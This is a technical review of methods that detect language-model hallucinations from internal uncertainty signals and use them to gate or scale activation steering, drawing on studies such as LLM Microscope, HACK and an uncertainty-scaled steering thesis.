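It is less clear how well TriLens would work during generation. The model processes a sequence that already contains the answer, and at least on HaluEval the wrong answers come from the dataset rather than the model. High entropy could therefore partly reflect text that the model was unlikely to write. The six comparison methods also don't include answer length, which can predict labelled errors surprisingly well. The paper mentions only "a fixed readout rule" for reducing an answer's tokens to one set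 of numbers, so its results don't show how well the signal identifies a wrong token within an answer.

### Adding the rank and probability of the chosen token

*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scored answers that the models wrote themselves. It also used the logit lens at every layer, but combined entropy with measures of the token that the model eventually outputs. These included the token's rank in each layer's distribution and its cross-entropy, which is the negative log of the probability that the layer gives it. A third measure, whether the token belongs to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given total, contributed little.

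Suppose a middle layer gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Rome" 0.1, and the model then writes "Rome". The layer's entropy is only 0.33 nats, which suggests confidence. The cross-entropy of "Rome" at that layer is 2.30 nats, and its rank is 2. Cross-entropy and rank can show that later layers changed the top-ranked token, which the middle layer's entropy can't.

Liu and colleagues used all the measures as inputs to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees (300 here), and trained it on answers labelled right or wrong. They tested six language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on TriviaQA and MMLU. For TriviaQA, they used GPT-4o to grade any answer that did not exactly match a reference answer.

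The classifier's AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU. On MMLU this was far better than asking the models for their confidence, which scored 0.49 to 0.63. On TriviaQA the advantage varied more between models. Confidence stated after answering scored 0.78 for Llama-3-8B, close to the classifier's 0.79, but 0.51 for Llama-2-13B, where the classifier scored 0.85.

The final layer's entropy and cross-entropy were the most important inputs on TriviaQA, and the last five or so layers generally mattered more than the rest. Yet for all six models, a classifier that used only the layers before the last beat one that used only the last layer. Both results can hold because the last layer may be the best single source while dozens of slightly weaker layers do better together, especially if the layers just before it carry nearly the same information.

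Liu and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on each layer's measures and found that early layers predicted correctness about as well as late ones. This seems to conflict with the unreliability of the logit lens, but the classifiers might be recognizing types of question the model often gets wrong, rather than measuring its doubt about a particular answer. The tuned lens decodes early layers more faithfully, but this seems to have done little to improve detection. On the three Llama models, it scored within 0.03 of the logit lens on both datasets.

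Simpler classifiers used only the hidden state at the first token of the answer. At the best layer, they predicted correctness on TriviaQA with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome. Later layers did better than early ones. These classifiers were nearly as accurate as the lens-based ones, but their AUROC on TriviaQA was lower, at only 0.62 to 0.77. Liu and colleagues' description of them as nearly as good therefore holds only for accuracy.

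The kind of question can matter as much as the layer. One measure in the study compares the distributions before and after each feed-forward network to estimate how much stored knowledge the network adds. It had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.77 on TriviaQA but only about 0.54 to 0.56 on MMLU.

Which layers carry the signal also depends on the measure. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, van Dijk (2026) trained a logistic regression on how unevenly each attention head spreads its weight. The useful signal lay mostly in the middle layers and on factual tokens such as names and numbers. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) used a layer-wise confidence score, which separated hallucinated answers several layers before the end but did so most clearly at the last layer.

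### Features that seem to represent uncertainty

Entropy summarises a whole distribution, but a hidden state may also contain a more specific sign of missing knowledge. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for such a sign. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has an activation that measures how strongly its direction is present. Many latents correspond to a recognisable topic or property.

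The researchers asked Gemma 2B questions about films, cities and songs, and dropped the cases where it refused to answer. They read the hidden state at a token just before the answer, so they scored the question rather than any part of the answer. For each latent they then computed

t = (mean activation before correct answers − mean activation before errors) / standard error

They compared these scores across the three topics and chose the latent with the most consistently high separation. The autoencoder was trained without labels, but they used labelled answers from half of the data to choose the latent.

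On separate test questions, the chosen latent predicted the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it activates on phrases such as a shooting "for reasons unknown" or a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Together, these results are good evidence that the hidden state represents something like uncertainty. The latent came from layer 13 of 18, the only layer of this model that the researchers examined, so the signal might be stronger in other layers. They found similar separations in the larger Gemma 2 9B, where they examined layers 10, 21 and 32 of 42.

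Ferrando and colleagues found other latents that distinguish entities the model can recall facts about from ones it can't. In Gemma 2 2B, these worked best from about layer 9 onward. Adding the direction for unknown entities to the hidden state made the model refuse almost all of a sample of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the direction for known entities could make it invent a birth date for a fictional athlete. These experiments show that the latents affect whether the model answers. For the separate latent that predicted wrong answers, the study reports only a correlation with errors.

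### Using an internal signal to choose between tokens

Activation Decoding, introduced by Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2024) in *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts*, was an early attempt to act on an internal signal. They noticed that the signal for a correct answer tends to be strong at a few positions in the prompt, while the signal for a wrong answer is spread more evenly. In one example, the prompt contains "hyposmia", a reduced sense of smell. The correct token, "Smell", stands out at that position, although the model normally outputs "Hearing".

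The method takes a candidate token v and uses the logit lens at a fairly late layer to get its probability s(i, v) at each prompt position i. A softmax over the positions turns these scores into a distribution, and the entropy of that distribution is E(v). This differs from the entropy in TriLens, which runs over the vocabulary. E(v) runs over positions, and each candidate has its own value. The method then adjusts the output:

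new P(v) ∝ exp(−λE(v)) · P(v)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty and was typically about 0.5. In a prompt with ten positions, a candidate with s = 1 at one position and 0 elsewhere has an entropy of 2.23, while one with equal scores everywhere has 2.30. With λ = 0.5, the first gains only about 4% relative to the second. Because all scores lie between 0 and 1, the published formula can never shift the ratio between two candidates by more than about 6% at that strength. The reported improvements look large for such a small correction, so the actual program may normalise something else, such as raw logits.

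On Llama-2-7B-chat, E(v) separated true answers from supplied false ones with an AUROC just above 0.75 at layers 26 and 28 of 32. The signal needs no training on labelled answers, although Chen and colleagues used labelled validation questions to choose the layer and λ.

Activation Decoding raised exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on model size. On TruthfulQA, the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose by 3.3 points for the 7B model, 4.8 for the 13B and 8.6 for the 70B. But truthfulness alone rose by only 0.3 points for the 7B model, and it fell by 2.2 for the 13B and 3.1 for the 70B. Most of the improvement came from fewer uninformative replies, and Chen and colleagues suggest that some of the new, more informative answers were wrong.

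Activation Decoding isn't activation steering, because it changes output probabilities and not hidden states. But it has an advantage over next-token entropy as a control signal, because E(v) differs between candidates and so indicates which token to favour, not only that several are plausible.

### Why a classifier can succeed where one layer fails

Entropy at one layer varies for many reasons besides factual error, including the number of ways a sentence could continue. A classifier can use other layers to remove some of that variation. Suppose differences in wording shift the entropy at layers 20 and 28 by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 1, and a factual error adds 0.3 at layer 20 only. Entropy at layer 20 alone then predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.58. If other causes make the difference in entropy between the two layers vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, using that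 difference instead raises the AUROC to 0.86.

A trained classifier learns such combinations, and it can also give a layer negative weight or ignore it. The detectors above could also use a whole answer. A rule that multiplies a steering vector by one layer's entropy at the current token can do none of this, so the results of TriLens and *LLM Microscope* are weak evidence for it. In a direct test of uncertainty-scaled steering, token-level AUROCs at layers 26 and 29 were close to chance.

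A classifier's score could replace raw entropy as the control signal, but the classifier would need to be trained on labelled tokens and checked during generation. A detector that reads every layer also produces its score only after the last layer has run, which is too late to edit a middle layer for the same token, so the system would have to run that token again or apply the score to the next one.

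Running TriLens at every token would also take up to roughly six times the arithmetic of running Llama-3-8B itself. It needs up to 96 multiplications by the model's output matrix, which has about half a billion entries. Reading one latent just before the answer starts avoids most of this computation and leaves time to steer the whole answer, but it can't show which tokens need steering.

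## Which errors come without uncertainty, and which uncertainty without error?

A model can be confident and wrong because its training text repeats a falsehood. It can also be confidently wrong on a question that it answers correctly in a different prompt. In tests of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the models were highly confident in roughly 9% to 43% of their wrong answers to questions they could otherwise answer. Uncertainty can be high when the model makes no error, because the question is ambiguous, several answers are right, or one answer can begin in several ways.

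### Why learned misconceptions have low entropy

Training adjusts a model's next-token probabilities to match how its training texts continue. Suppose 95% of the texts that complete a certain sentence give the same false answer and 5% give the true one. A model that has learned these proportions gives the false answer a probability of 0.95, and the entropy is 0.20 nats. If the proportions were reversed, the model would be right and the entropy would still be 0.20, because entropy doesn't depend on which answer has which probability. Semantic entropy doesn't help much, because there is a 60% chance that ten samples would all give the false answer.

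*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* lists four causes of hallucination. Uncertainty often exposes three of them: missing knowledge or weak reasoning, too much randomness, and unfaithful generation. The fourth, wrong stored knowledge, usually produces errors with low uncertainty, for which the paper recommends retrieving documents or editing the stored facts.

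Confident errors are also a problem for systems that use entropy to decide when to retrieve documents, such as the controller described in *Look Before You Leap* (2026). Hallucinations generally had higher entropy than correct answers, but the two groups overlapped at an entropy of about 0.4. In that overlap, the model was confident of common misconceptions, such as a popular but incorrect quotation, so the controller skipped the retrieval that might have corrected them.

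### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues looked for confident errors that misconceptions can't explain. They first selected questions that a model could answer. The model saw three worked examples and then answered each question six times, once by always taking the most likely token and five times with moderate random sampling. They kept a question only if all six answers matched the reference exactly.

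The researchers then put the same questions into different prompts. One prompt imitated a child asking for help with a school project. Another contained deliberate spelling mistakes and described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a test. If the model now answered wrongly, the researchers counted the answer as a hallucination despite knowledge.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, added more natural prompts. Models gave wrong answers to about 4% to 14% of the questions they had answered correctly six times, depending on the model, dataset and type of prompt. For example, Llama-3.1-8B normally answered that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but said it was the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

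Both papers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. To separate certain answers from uncertain ones, they chose the threshold T that minimised

(wrong answers with certainty above T) + (right answers with certainty below T)

Suppose four right answers have certainties of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four wrong ones have 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A certainty threshold T between 0.3 and 0.4 misclassifies only the wrong answer at 0.7, so one in four errors is confident. The researchers set T on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This was the cautious choice, because in the natural mix, where right answers outnumber wrong ones, T came out lower and more errors counted as confident.

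The table gives the share of confident errors in *HACK* for Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Natural Questions is a set of real Google queries.

| Certainty measure | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, instruct | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6% | 22.4% | 39.6% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1% | 21.8% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
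| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 22.8% | 20.0% | 31.2% |

Across six models, the shares ranged from 9% to 43%. The earlier paper found 10% to 40%.

Instruction tuning made the model more confident in its errors. About 20% of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the instruct model's had 0.9 or more. The shares in the table rise less consistently because each model has its own threshold. A threshold chosen for one model would work badly on the other. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was at least as confident in its errors as the 9-billion version.

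All these percentages leave out questions that the model never answered correctly. Models failed all six attempts on 60% to 64% of Natural Questions, and misconceptions would fall into this group. The share of confident errors among all errors could therefore be higher or lower. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) argues that as models learn to admit that they don't know, the remaining errors are mostly confident ones. But it defines a confident answer as one that doesn't express uncertainty in words, and such an answer can still have high entropy.

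Some of the answers counted as errors may also be right. Two of the six examples in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* look correct. One gives "species richness" as the term for the number of species in an area, where the reference answer was "biodiversity". The other names Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*, which is true of the remake. Models are likely to be confident in correct answers, so mislabeling them as errors inflates the share of errors that are confident. Such cases are probably too rare to explain that share, since a manual check of 40 hallucinations for *HACK* found only one that was essentially correct.

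### Whether the same errors recur

Any imperfect measure puts some errors above its threshold, so confident errors could be noise. To test this, Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors from the child prompt with those from the Alice and Bob prompt. They measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of errors in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

For Mistral on TriviaQA, with first-token probability as the measure, the sets of confident errors under the two prompts had a similarity of 28%, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. If both sets are equally large, a similarity of 28% means that about 44% of the confident errors under one prompt recur under the other. The similarity exceeded the random level in all 36 combinations of model, dataset and measure.

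However, random sets are a weak comparison. An equal number of Mistral's least confident errors had a similarity of 23%, so much of the recurrence may occur because a question's confidence is similar under both prompts. The instruct version had a larger difference, with a similarity of 36% for the most confident errors and 14% for the least confident. Confident errors seem to be partly systematic, but many depend on the prompt, and asking the question another way might expose some of them.

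### How existing remedies do on confident errors

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* tested three rules that withhold an answer when uncertainty is too high. All three missed a substantial share of errors on questions the model could answer, and the rule based on the number of different answers among several samples did worst.

*HACK* measured what share of confident errors each remedy caught. Prompts that ask the model to reflect caught the smallest share, uncertainty-based rules caught somewhat more, and probes caught the most. A probe on the 15th layer's hidden state caught confident errors almost as well as other errors. When the researchers raised the share of confident errors in its training data to 65%, the probe outperformed the existing methods by 1% to 5%.

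Uncertainty-based rules do poorly on these errors partly because the researchers selected the errors for their low measured uncertainty. The probe's success is more informative, since it suggests that the hidden state contains some sign of these errors that the output probabilities lack.

In the same paper, steering 48 attention heads with inference-time intervention corrected 13% to 21% of TriviaQA errors on questions the model could answer, but only 5% to 7% on questions it couldn't. This is good evidence that steering works mainly by bringing out facts the model already stores.

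An uncertainty gate is therefore most useful for errors where the model stores the answer but is uncertain of it, which *HACK* calls hesitation. When the model is uncertain because it doesn't store the answer, the gate turns on steering that rarely helps. The main steering results don't separate confident errors from uncertain ones, so they don't show whether steering would correct confident errors if a gate turned it on for them.

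### Uncertainty when nothing is wrong

Some questions have more than one reading. "Biweekly" can mean twice a week or every two weeks, so a biweekly newsletter has either 104 or 26 issues a year. If a model gives these readings probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the entropy over the two answers is 0.61 nats. Knowing more about newsletters might shift these probabilities, but only the person asking can say which reading they meant.

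Other questions have several right answers. Asked for a prime number below ten, a model might give 2, 3, 5 and 7 equal probability. The entropy is then 1.39 nats, although all four answers are correct. Semantic entropy is just as high, because the answers differ in meaning, so it can't distinguish four right answers from four guesses.

Choices of style also raise token entropy, as in the Eiffel Tower example. Simhi and colleagues skipped tokens such as "The", "answer" and "is" before measuring the first-token probability, because these come before the answer itself. They also noticed that later tokens often had high certainty whether or not the answer was correct. A steering rule that uses raw entropy at every token would be triggered by the choice of opening words and could then miss a wrong fact that follows.

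Irrelevant text can change an uncertainty score. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 a set of 24 short factual questions and inserted a counting sequence (1, 2, 3 and so on) of up to 20,000 tokens before the answer. The question and answer stayed the same, and they checked that the answer remained the model's most likely continuation. Scores that add up uncertainty over tokens rose as the sequence grew, while averages such as mean entropy converged toward the level of the highly predictable counting sequence.

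### Kinds of uncertainty in the hidden states

A single number can't show whether a model is uncertain because the question is ambiguous or because it lacks a fact. Braun and colleagues tried to read the kind of uncertainty from the hidden state, using four categories:

- ambiguity, when the text is vague or has several readings
- incompleteness, when information or knowledge is missing
- conflicting evidence, when claims or sources disagree
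- general uncertainty, which covers doubt with no particular cause.

The researchers started with published lists of 61 words that express doubt, such as "unclear" and "contradictory", and 348 that express certainty. A separate language model assigned each word to one of the four categories. For each word, the researchers then used the J-lens to find the direction in the middle of the network that makes the model more likely to produce it. The J-lens is similar to the logit lens, but it estimates the average effect of the later layers instead of treating that effect as zero.

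Within each category, they averaged the directions for doubt and subtracted the average for certainty. They then adjusted the four results to be perpendicular to one another. If these four directions are the columns of a matrix U, the reading for a token with hidden state h is

α = Uᵀ · h / |h|

where |h| is the length of h. Each of the four numbers in α measures how far the hidden state points toward one kind of uncertainty. The construction needs no answers labelled right or wrong.

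To predict errors, the researchers combined the four numbers into one score at the end of the model's reasoning and multiplied it by the mean entropy of the reasoning. They tested this on three recent reasoning models, averaging over four benchmarks. They compared only answers of similar length, because length alone had an AUROC of 0.69 without this control and 0.52 with it. The AUROC of the combined score was 0.68 for Gemma 4, 0.71 for Qwen3.5 and 0.68 for Magistral 1.1, compared with 0.66, 0.69 and 0.63 for mean entropy alone. The improvement is modest, and because the score combines several measures, it doesn't show whether one kind of uncertainty predicts errors better than another.

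The evidence that the model itself separates the four kinds is weaker. Braun and colleagues wrote 12 pairs of prompts for each category. In one pair, both prompts describe a morning van and an evening van, but one then says that "it" was loaded and the other says that the morning van was. They averaged the differences in hidden state between the paired prompts and checked which words the resulting direction favoured.

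For the ambiguity direction in Qwen3.5, "ambiguous" and "ambiguity" ranked second and fifth among 248,320 tokens, although the prompts contained neither word. "Controversial" and "contentious" ranked high for the conflicting-evidence direction, and words about being unable ranked high for the incompleteness direction. Random directions gave no meaningful words.

But these directions overlap considerably. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if perpendicular, and for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence it was 0.51 to 0.65. With a similarity of 0.6, a hidden state exactly along the ambiguity direction would also score 0.6 for incompleteness. The four directions in U don't overlap, but only because the researchers made them perpendicular. The paper doesn't report how often the readings identify the right kind of uncertainty in new text,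 so this would need testing before a controller used them to treat each kind differently.

The researchers also steered Qwen3.5 along each direction:

h̃ = h + λ · |h| · u

Here u is one of the four directions and λ sets the strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length. The edits covered layers 32 to 54 of 64, either while the model read the question or over 50 tokens of its reasoning. The model became hesitant even on simple questions. This is evidence that the directions influence what the model writes, but it comes from example responses by one model. The experiment increased uncertainty, so it doesn't show that steering in the opposite direction would correct an error.

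### The limit this puts on an uncertainty gate

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, 30 of them with high confidence. Steering applied only when uncertainty is high would miss at least those 30 errors. Even if it corrected every error it reached, accuracy could rise only from 90% to 97%.

Steering can still be useful without catching every error. Suppose the gate fires on the other 70 errors and on 200 of the 900 right answers. Suppose also that steering corrects 20% of those errors, near the top of the range in *HACK*, and makes 2% of those right answers wrong.

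| Hypothetical outcome | Steering every answer | Steering only uncertain answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers steered | 100 | 70 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 20 | 14 |
| Right answers steered | 900 | 200 |
| Right answers spoiled | 18 | 4 |
| Net gain in right answers | 2 | 10 |

The gate loses six corrections but prevents 14 new errors. If steering introduced errors into fewer than about 0.9% of the correct answers it was applied to, steering every answer would be better. The case also assumes that steering corrects confident and uncertain errors equally often. If it corrected confident errors less often, the gate would lose fewer corrections by skipping them.

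With a lower threshold, the gate would steer some of the 30 confident errors, but it would also steer more correct answers. Uncertainty-scaled steering steers confident errors least, and USteer, which steers toward lower uncertainty, also does poorly on them. A probe like the one in *HACK* could identify some of the 30 for steering without a lower threshold, if someone has labelled enough of the model's confident errors to train it.

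## What happens when uncertainty sets the strength of steering at each token?

In its most direct test, uncertainty-scaled steering mostly did worse than constant-strength steering. Obule scaled a truthfulness vector by three uncertainty signals in four open models. On TruthfulQA, constant-strength steering beat every scaled version for three of the models. For the fourth, Mistral-7B, the best scaled version got about five more of the 817 questions right. Obule attributes the losses to the signals barely distinguishing wrong tokens from right ones. The measurements support this explanation, but it doesn't fully account for the losses, and some reported results don't fit the method's own formulas.

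### How the scaling works

Obule keeps the steering vector v fixed and adds α(t) · v to the hidden state at token t. Writing g(t) for the uncertainty signal after some adjustments, the thesis tests three rules for computing α(t) from the base strength α:

- multiplicative: α(t) = α · g(t)
- additive: α(t) = α + g(t)
- maximum: α(t) is the larger of α and g(t).

All three clip α(t) to between 0 and 2α. At the default base strength of 0.15, no token should therefore get more than 0.30.

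For entropy, the starting value is normalised entropy, which is entropy divided by its maximum possible value for the vocabulary. An optional centring step then subtracts the mean or median over the answer's tokens. Some configurations also replace negative values with zero. The thesis doesn't list which configurations used the optional steps.

The multiplicative rule has one more step, which preserves the mean:

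α(t) ← α · α(t) / (average of α(t) over the answer)

This makes the average strength over the answer equal to α, so the rule moves steering from some tokens to others without changing the total.

Obule scales the steering strength only at the last two steered layers. In the 7B models, Obule adds the steering vector at eight of the 32 layers (8, 11, 14 and so on up to 29). Layers 26 and 29 use α(t), and the other six use the constant α. In Llama-2-13B, Obule steers ten layers and scales only the last two, 34 and 37. Obule chose this restriction after a grid search on Llama-2-7B, in which scaling at all the steered layers could make the text less fluent.

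Most of the steering therefore stays static even in the scaled versions. Obule measured the distance between hidden states from truthful and untruthful prompts, which is the length of the steering vector before it is multiplied by α. This distance grew from 13.4 at layer 8 to 38.8 at layer 29. If the vectors used for steering have these lengths, layers 26 and 29 contribute about 38% of the total length added across the eight layers.

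Obule interprets the growing distance as a sign that later layers represent truthfulness more distinctly. But hidden state vectors usually get longer with depth as each layer adds its output, which would increase the distance anyway.

### Five tokens under each rule

Suppose an answer has five tokens with normalised entropies of 0.02, 0.05, 0.20, 0.03 and 0.10, and α is 0.15. Without centring, the rules give these strengths:

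| Normalised entropy | Multiplicative, before preserving the mean | Multiplicative, after preserving the mean | Additive | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0030 | 0.038 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.0075 | 0.094 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.20 | 0.0300 | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.03 | 0.0045 | 0.056 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.0150 | 0.188 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.0120 | 0.150 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Multiplying steering strength by raw normalised entropy would almost switch steering off, leaving an average strength of 0.012. Preserving the mean corrects this but raises the third token's strength to 0.375, above the limit of 0.30. If clipping comes last, it reduces that token's strength to 0.30 and the average to 0.135. The two steps can therefore conflict, and the thesis doesn't specify which has priority.

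The additive rule steers almost 50% more than static steering at the scaled layers, and the maximum rule steers 7% more. So a difference in accuracy between these rules and static steering could come from the amount of steering rather than its placement.

Centring subtracts the mean entropy of 0.08, so only the third and fifth tokens stay positive, at 0.12 and 0.02. The multiplicative rule then leaves the other three tokens unsteered. Preserving the mean strength gives the third and fifth tokens strengths of 0.64 and 0.11, but clipping the 0.64 to 0.30 cuts the average across all five tokens to 0.08, about half of α. Under the maximum rule, every token gets 0.15, as in static steering, because even the highest centred entropy, 0.12, is less than 0.15. If the additive rule keeps the negative values, the strengths run from 0.09 to 0.27 and average 0.15.

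Preserving the mean also requires a complete answer. In a multiple-choice test, the program can process each candidate answer as a whole. During generation, the later tokens don't exist yet, and the thesis doesn't explain how the program computes the average in that case.

Other methods avoid this problem. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026), which steers models that take images as well as text, standardises each token's entropy using a mean and standard deviation measured beforehand on separate data. The standardised entropy then sets an upper limit on the steering strength at each step.

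*Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) sets the steering strength by the percentile of a step's entropy. It steers only above a threshold, and the strength rises from a chosen minimum at the threshold to 1 at the highest percentile. With a minimum of 0.2 and a threshold at the 80th percentile, a step at the 90th percentile gets a strength of 0.6. Only the rank of the entropy matters, so it makes no difference that normalised entropies are small.

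*TRACESTEER* (2026) learns the relation between entropy and steering strength instead of fixing it with a formula. It works on diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds. It sets the strength from the average entropy in the previous round and how far generation has progressed, so the same entropy can lead to different strengths at different stages.

### The multiple-choice results

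Obule tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-2-13B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. Each of three signals (entropy, Mahalanobis distance and a version of RAUQ) was combined with each of three rules, giving nine scaled versions per model.

Obule's RAUQ signal differs from the one Vazhentsev and colleagues published, so the results don't directly test the published method. The published signal combines token probability with attention to the preceding token and uses the middle layers. Obule instead describes a running average of how widely attention heads spread their weight, and on Llama-2-7B reads it from three heads in each of layers 26 and 29.

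According to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the 817 questions have about five answer options each, for a total of 4,114. The thesis has the same number of pairs. The table gives accuracy, including the lowest and highest among the nine scaled versions.

| Model | TruthfulQA, unsteered | TruthfulQA, static | TruthfulQA, scaled | CREAK, unsteered | CREAK, static | CREAK, scaled |
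|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.313 | 0.430 | 0.401–0.410 | 0.791 | 0.865 | 0.858–0.862 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.355 | 0.496 | 0.472–0.480 | 0.647 | 0.754 | 0.748–0.752 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.504 | 0.546 | 0.543–0.552 | 0.886 | 0.894 | 0.896–0.897 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.229 | 0.291 | 0.274–0.278 | 0.849 | 0.866 | 0.861–0.866 |

Static steering improved every model on both benchmarks. On Llama-2-7B, the scaled versions kept only 75% to 83% of that gain on TruthfulQA, and even the best one got about 16 fewer questions right than static steering. The best scaled version fell short by 13 questions on Llama-2-13B and by 11 on Qwen. The Qwen result is less informative because the model's unsteered accuracy was close to guessing, which would get at least 20%.

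For Mistral, entropy with the maximum rule scored 0.552, compared with 0.546 for static steering, a gain of about five questions. This was the best of nine versions. The nine averaged 0.548, about two questions better than static steering, and one did slightly worse than static steering. On CREAK, all nine beat static steering for Mistral, but only by about three or four claims out of 1,371.

Obule reports neither significance tests nor how many answers changed in each direction, so the gain of five questions could easily be chance. The nine small gains on CREAK are also weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because all nine versions use the same model, the same claims and the same static steering in six of the eight layers.

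The losses on the two Llama models are more convincing because they are larger and occur in all nine versions on TruthfulQA. They nearly disappear on CREAK, where the best scaled version trails by about four claims on the 7B model and three on the 13B. Obule suggests that TruthfulQA is more sensitive because it is more ambiguous and adversarial. It also has more options per question, so a small change in the options' scores may be more likely to change which one ranks first.

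Researchers could test the effect of the number of options directly, because the newer version of TruthfulQA has a two-option format. *DISCO* (2025), another steering study, uses that version, while Obule uses the original.

The multiplicative rule may also distort comparisons between options. Suppose two candidate answers begin with the same token, whose normalised entropy is 0.05. If the average entropy is 0.08 over the first candidate and 0.04 over the second, preserving the mean strength gives that token a strength of 0.094 in the first and 0.188 in the second. The program then scores the same token under two different amounts of steering, so part of the difference between the options comes from the scaling.

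### Results with a stronger base strength

Obule also ran Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA with α at 0.4. Static steering scored 0.455, while scaling it by entropy scored 0.464, by Mahalanobis distance 0.457, and by RAUQ 0.458. Obule concludes that scaling can help when the underlying steering is strong enough.

This evidence is weak. Entropy gave a gain of about seven questions, and the other two signals gave gains of only two or three. The results come from one model, again without a significance test.

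According to the thesis, accuracy peaks at the default α of 0.15, but in this run static steering got about 20 more questions right at 0.4. The main comparison therefore used a base strength below the best one tested for this model. Obule doesn't report side effects at 0.4, so the higher accuracy may have come with a greater loss of fluency.

### Results on free-form answers

In another experiment, three of the models wrote their own answers to 100 TruthfulQA questions, with α at 0.15. A Llama 2 model trained as a judge by the Allen Institute for AI marked whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. The table gives the number of truthful answers, followed by the number of informative ones.

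| Method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 94, 88 | 94, 88 | 94, 88 |
| Static | 90, 90 | 94, 100 | 95, 3 |
| Scaled by entropy | 83, 98 | 92, 88 | 96, 9 |
| Scaled by RAUQ | 83, 98 | 92, 81 | 93, 8 |

On Llama-2-7B, both scaled versions gave seven fewer truthful answers and eight more informative answers than static steering. Obule read the outputs and found that scaling tended to make answers longer, less focused and more speculative, so the judge may have counted extra length as information.

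The other models don't show the same trade-off. On Mistral, scaling produced two fewer truthful answers and 12 or 19 fewer informative ones. On Qwen, scaling by entropy produced one more truthful answer than static steering, but almost no answers were informative under either method. The thesis describes scaling as consistently harmful to truthfulness in free-form generation, but the results support this clearly for one model and weakly for another.

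The scores without steering are hard to interpret because they are identical for three different models. Obule computed them from one fixed set of baseline answers, apparently the same set for every model. If so, the baseline for at least two of the models consists of another model's answers. Qwen's apparent drop from 88 informative answers to 3 may therefore not be an effect of steering. Obule describes even Qwen's unsteered outputs as frequently incoherent, which is hard to reconcile with 88 informative answers. Comparing static with scaled steering avoids this problem.

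Obule attributes the poor results in generation to uncertainty being widespread and correlated from one token to the next. Feedback may also be a cause. In a multiple-choice test the words are fixed, so a badly placed edit can only change their probabilities. During generation, the edit can change which word the model writes, and that word then influences every later token. If the new wording raises entropy, the rule also steers harder at those later tokens.

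### The token-level test

Obule's explanation for the mixed results starts from an assumption behind the method, that uncertainty is higher on wrong tokens than on right ones. To test it, the thesis takes 100 TruthfulQA questions and compares the tokens of a correct answer with those of an incorrect answer, using Llama-2-7B. The AUROCs at the two scaled layers were close to 0.5:

| Signal | Layer 26 | Layer 29 |
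|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.517 | 0.515 |
| RAUQ | 0.511 | 0.512 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.500 | not recorded |

If the test covered about 1,000 tokens of each kind, the standard error would be roughly 0.013, so even the highest value would be consistent with guessing. The true standard error would be larger because tokens from the same answer are not independent.

Obule acknowledges that the labels are only proxies. Every token in an incorrect answer counts as wrong, including the harmless ones. In one of the thesis's examples, the question is what a monkey raised in a human household will learn to do. The correct answer is that it will learn to interact with humans, and an incorrect one is that it will learn human language. Both answers begin with "It will learn", so the first three of the incorrect answer's five words match the correct one.

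These harmless tokens pull the AUROC toward 0.5. Suppose four-fifths of the tokens in incorrect answers contain no error and have the same distribution of entropies as the tokens in correct answers. An overall AUROC of 0.517 would then mean an AUROC of 0.585 for the remaining fifth, which is still weak but noticeably better than guessing.

Entropy has another limitation when the candidate answers are given. After "It will learn", the model's next-token distribution is the same whether the supplied next token is "human" or "to". The entropy, which measures how many continuations seem plausible, is therefore identical where the right and wrong answers diverge. The probability of the supplied token would differ between the two, so it might distinguish them better.

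Obule found that mean token entropy over a whole answer tended to be somewhat higher for incorrect answers, though correct and incorrect answers overlapped substantially. This is consistent with the token-level AUROC of 0.517, because averaging over ten independent tokens could raise it to about 0.55.

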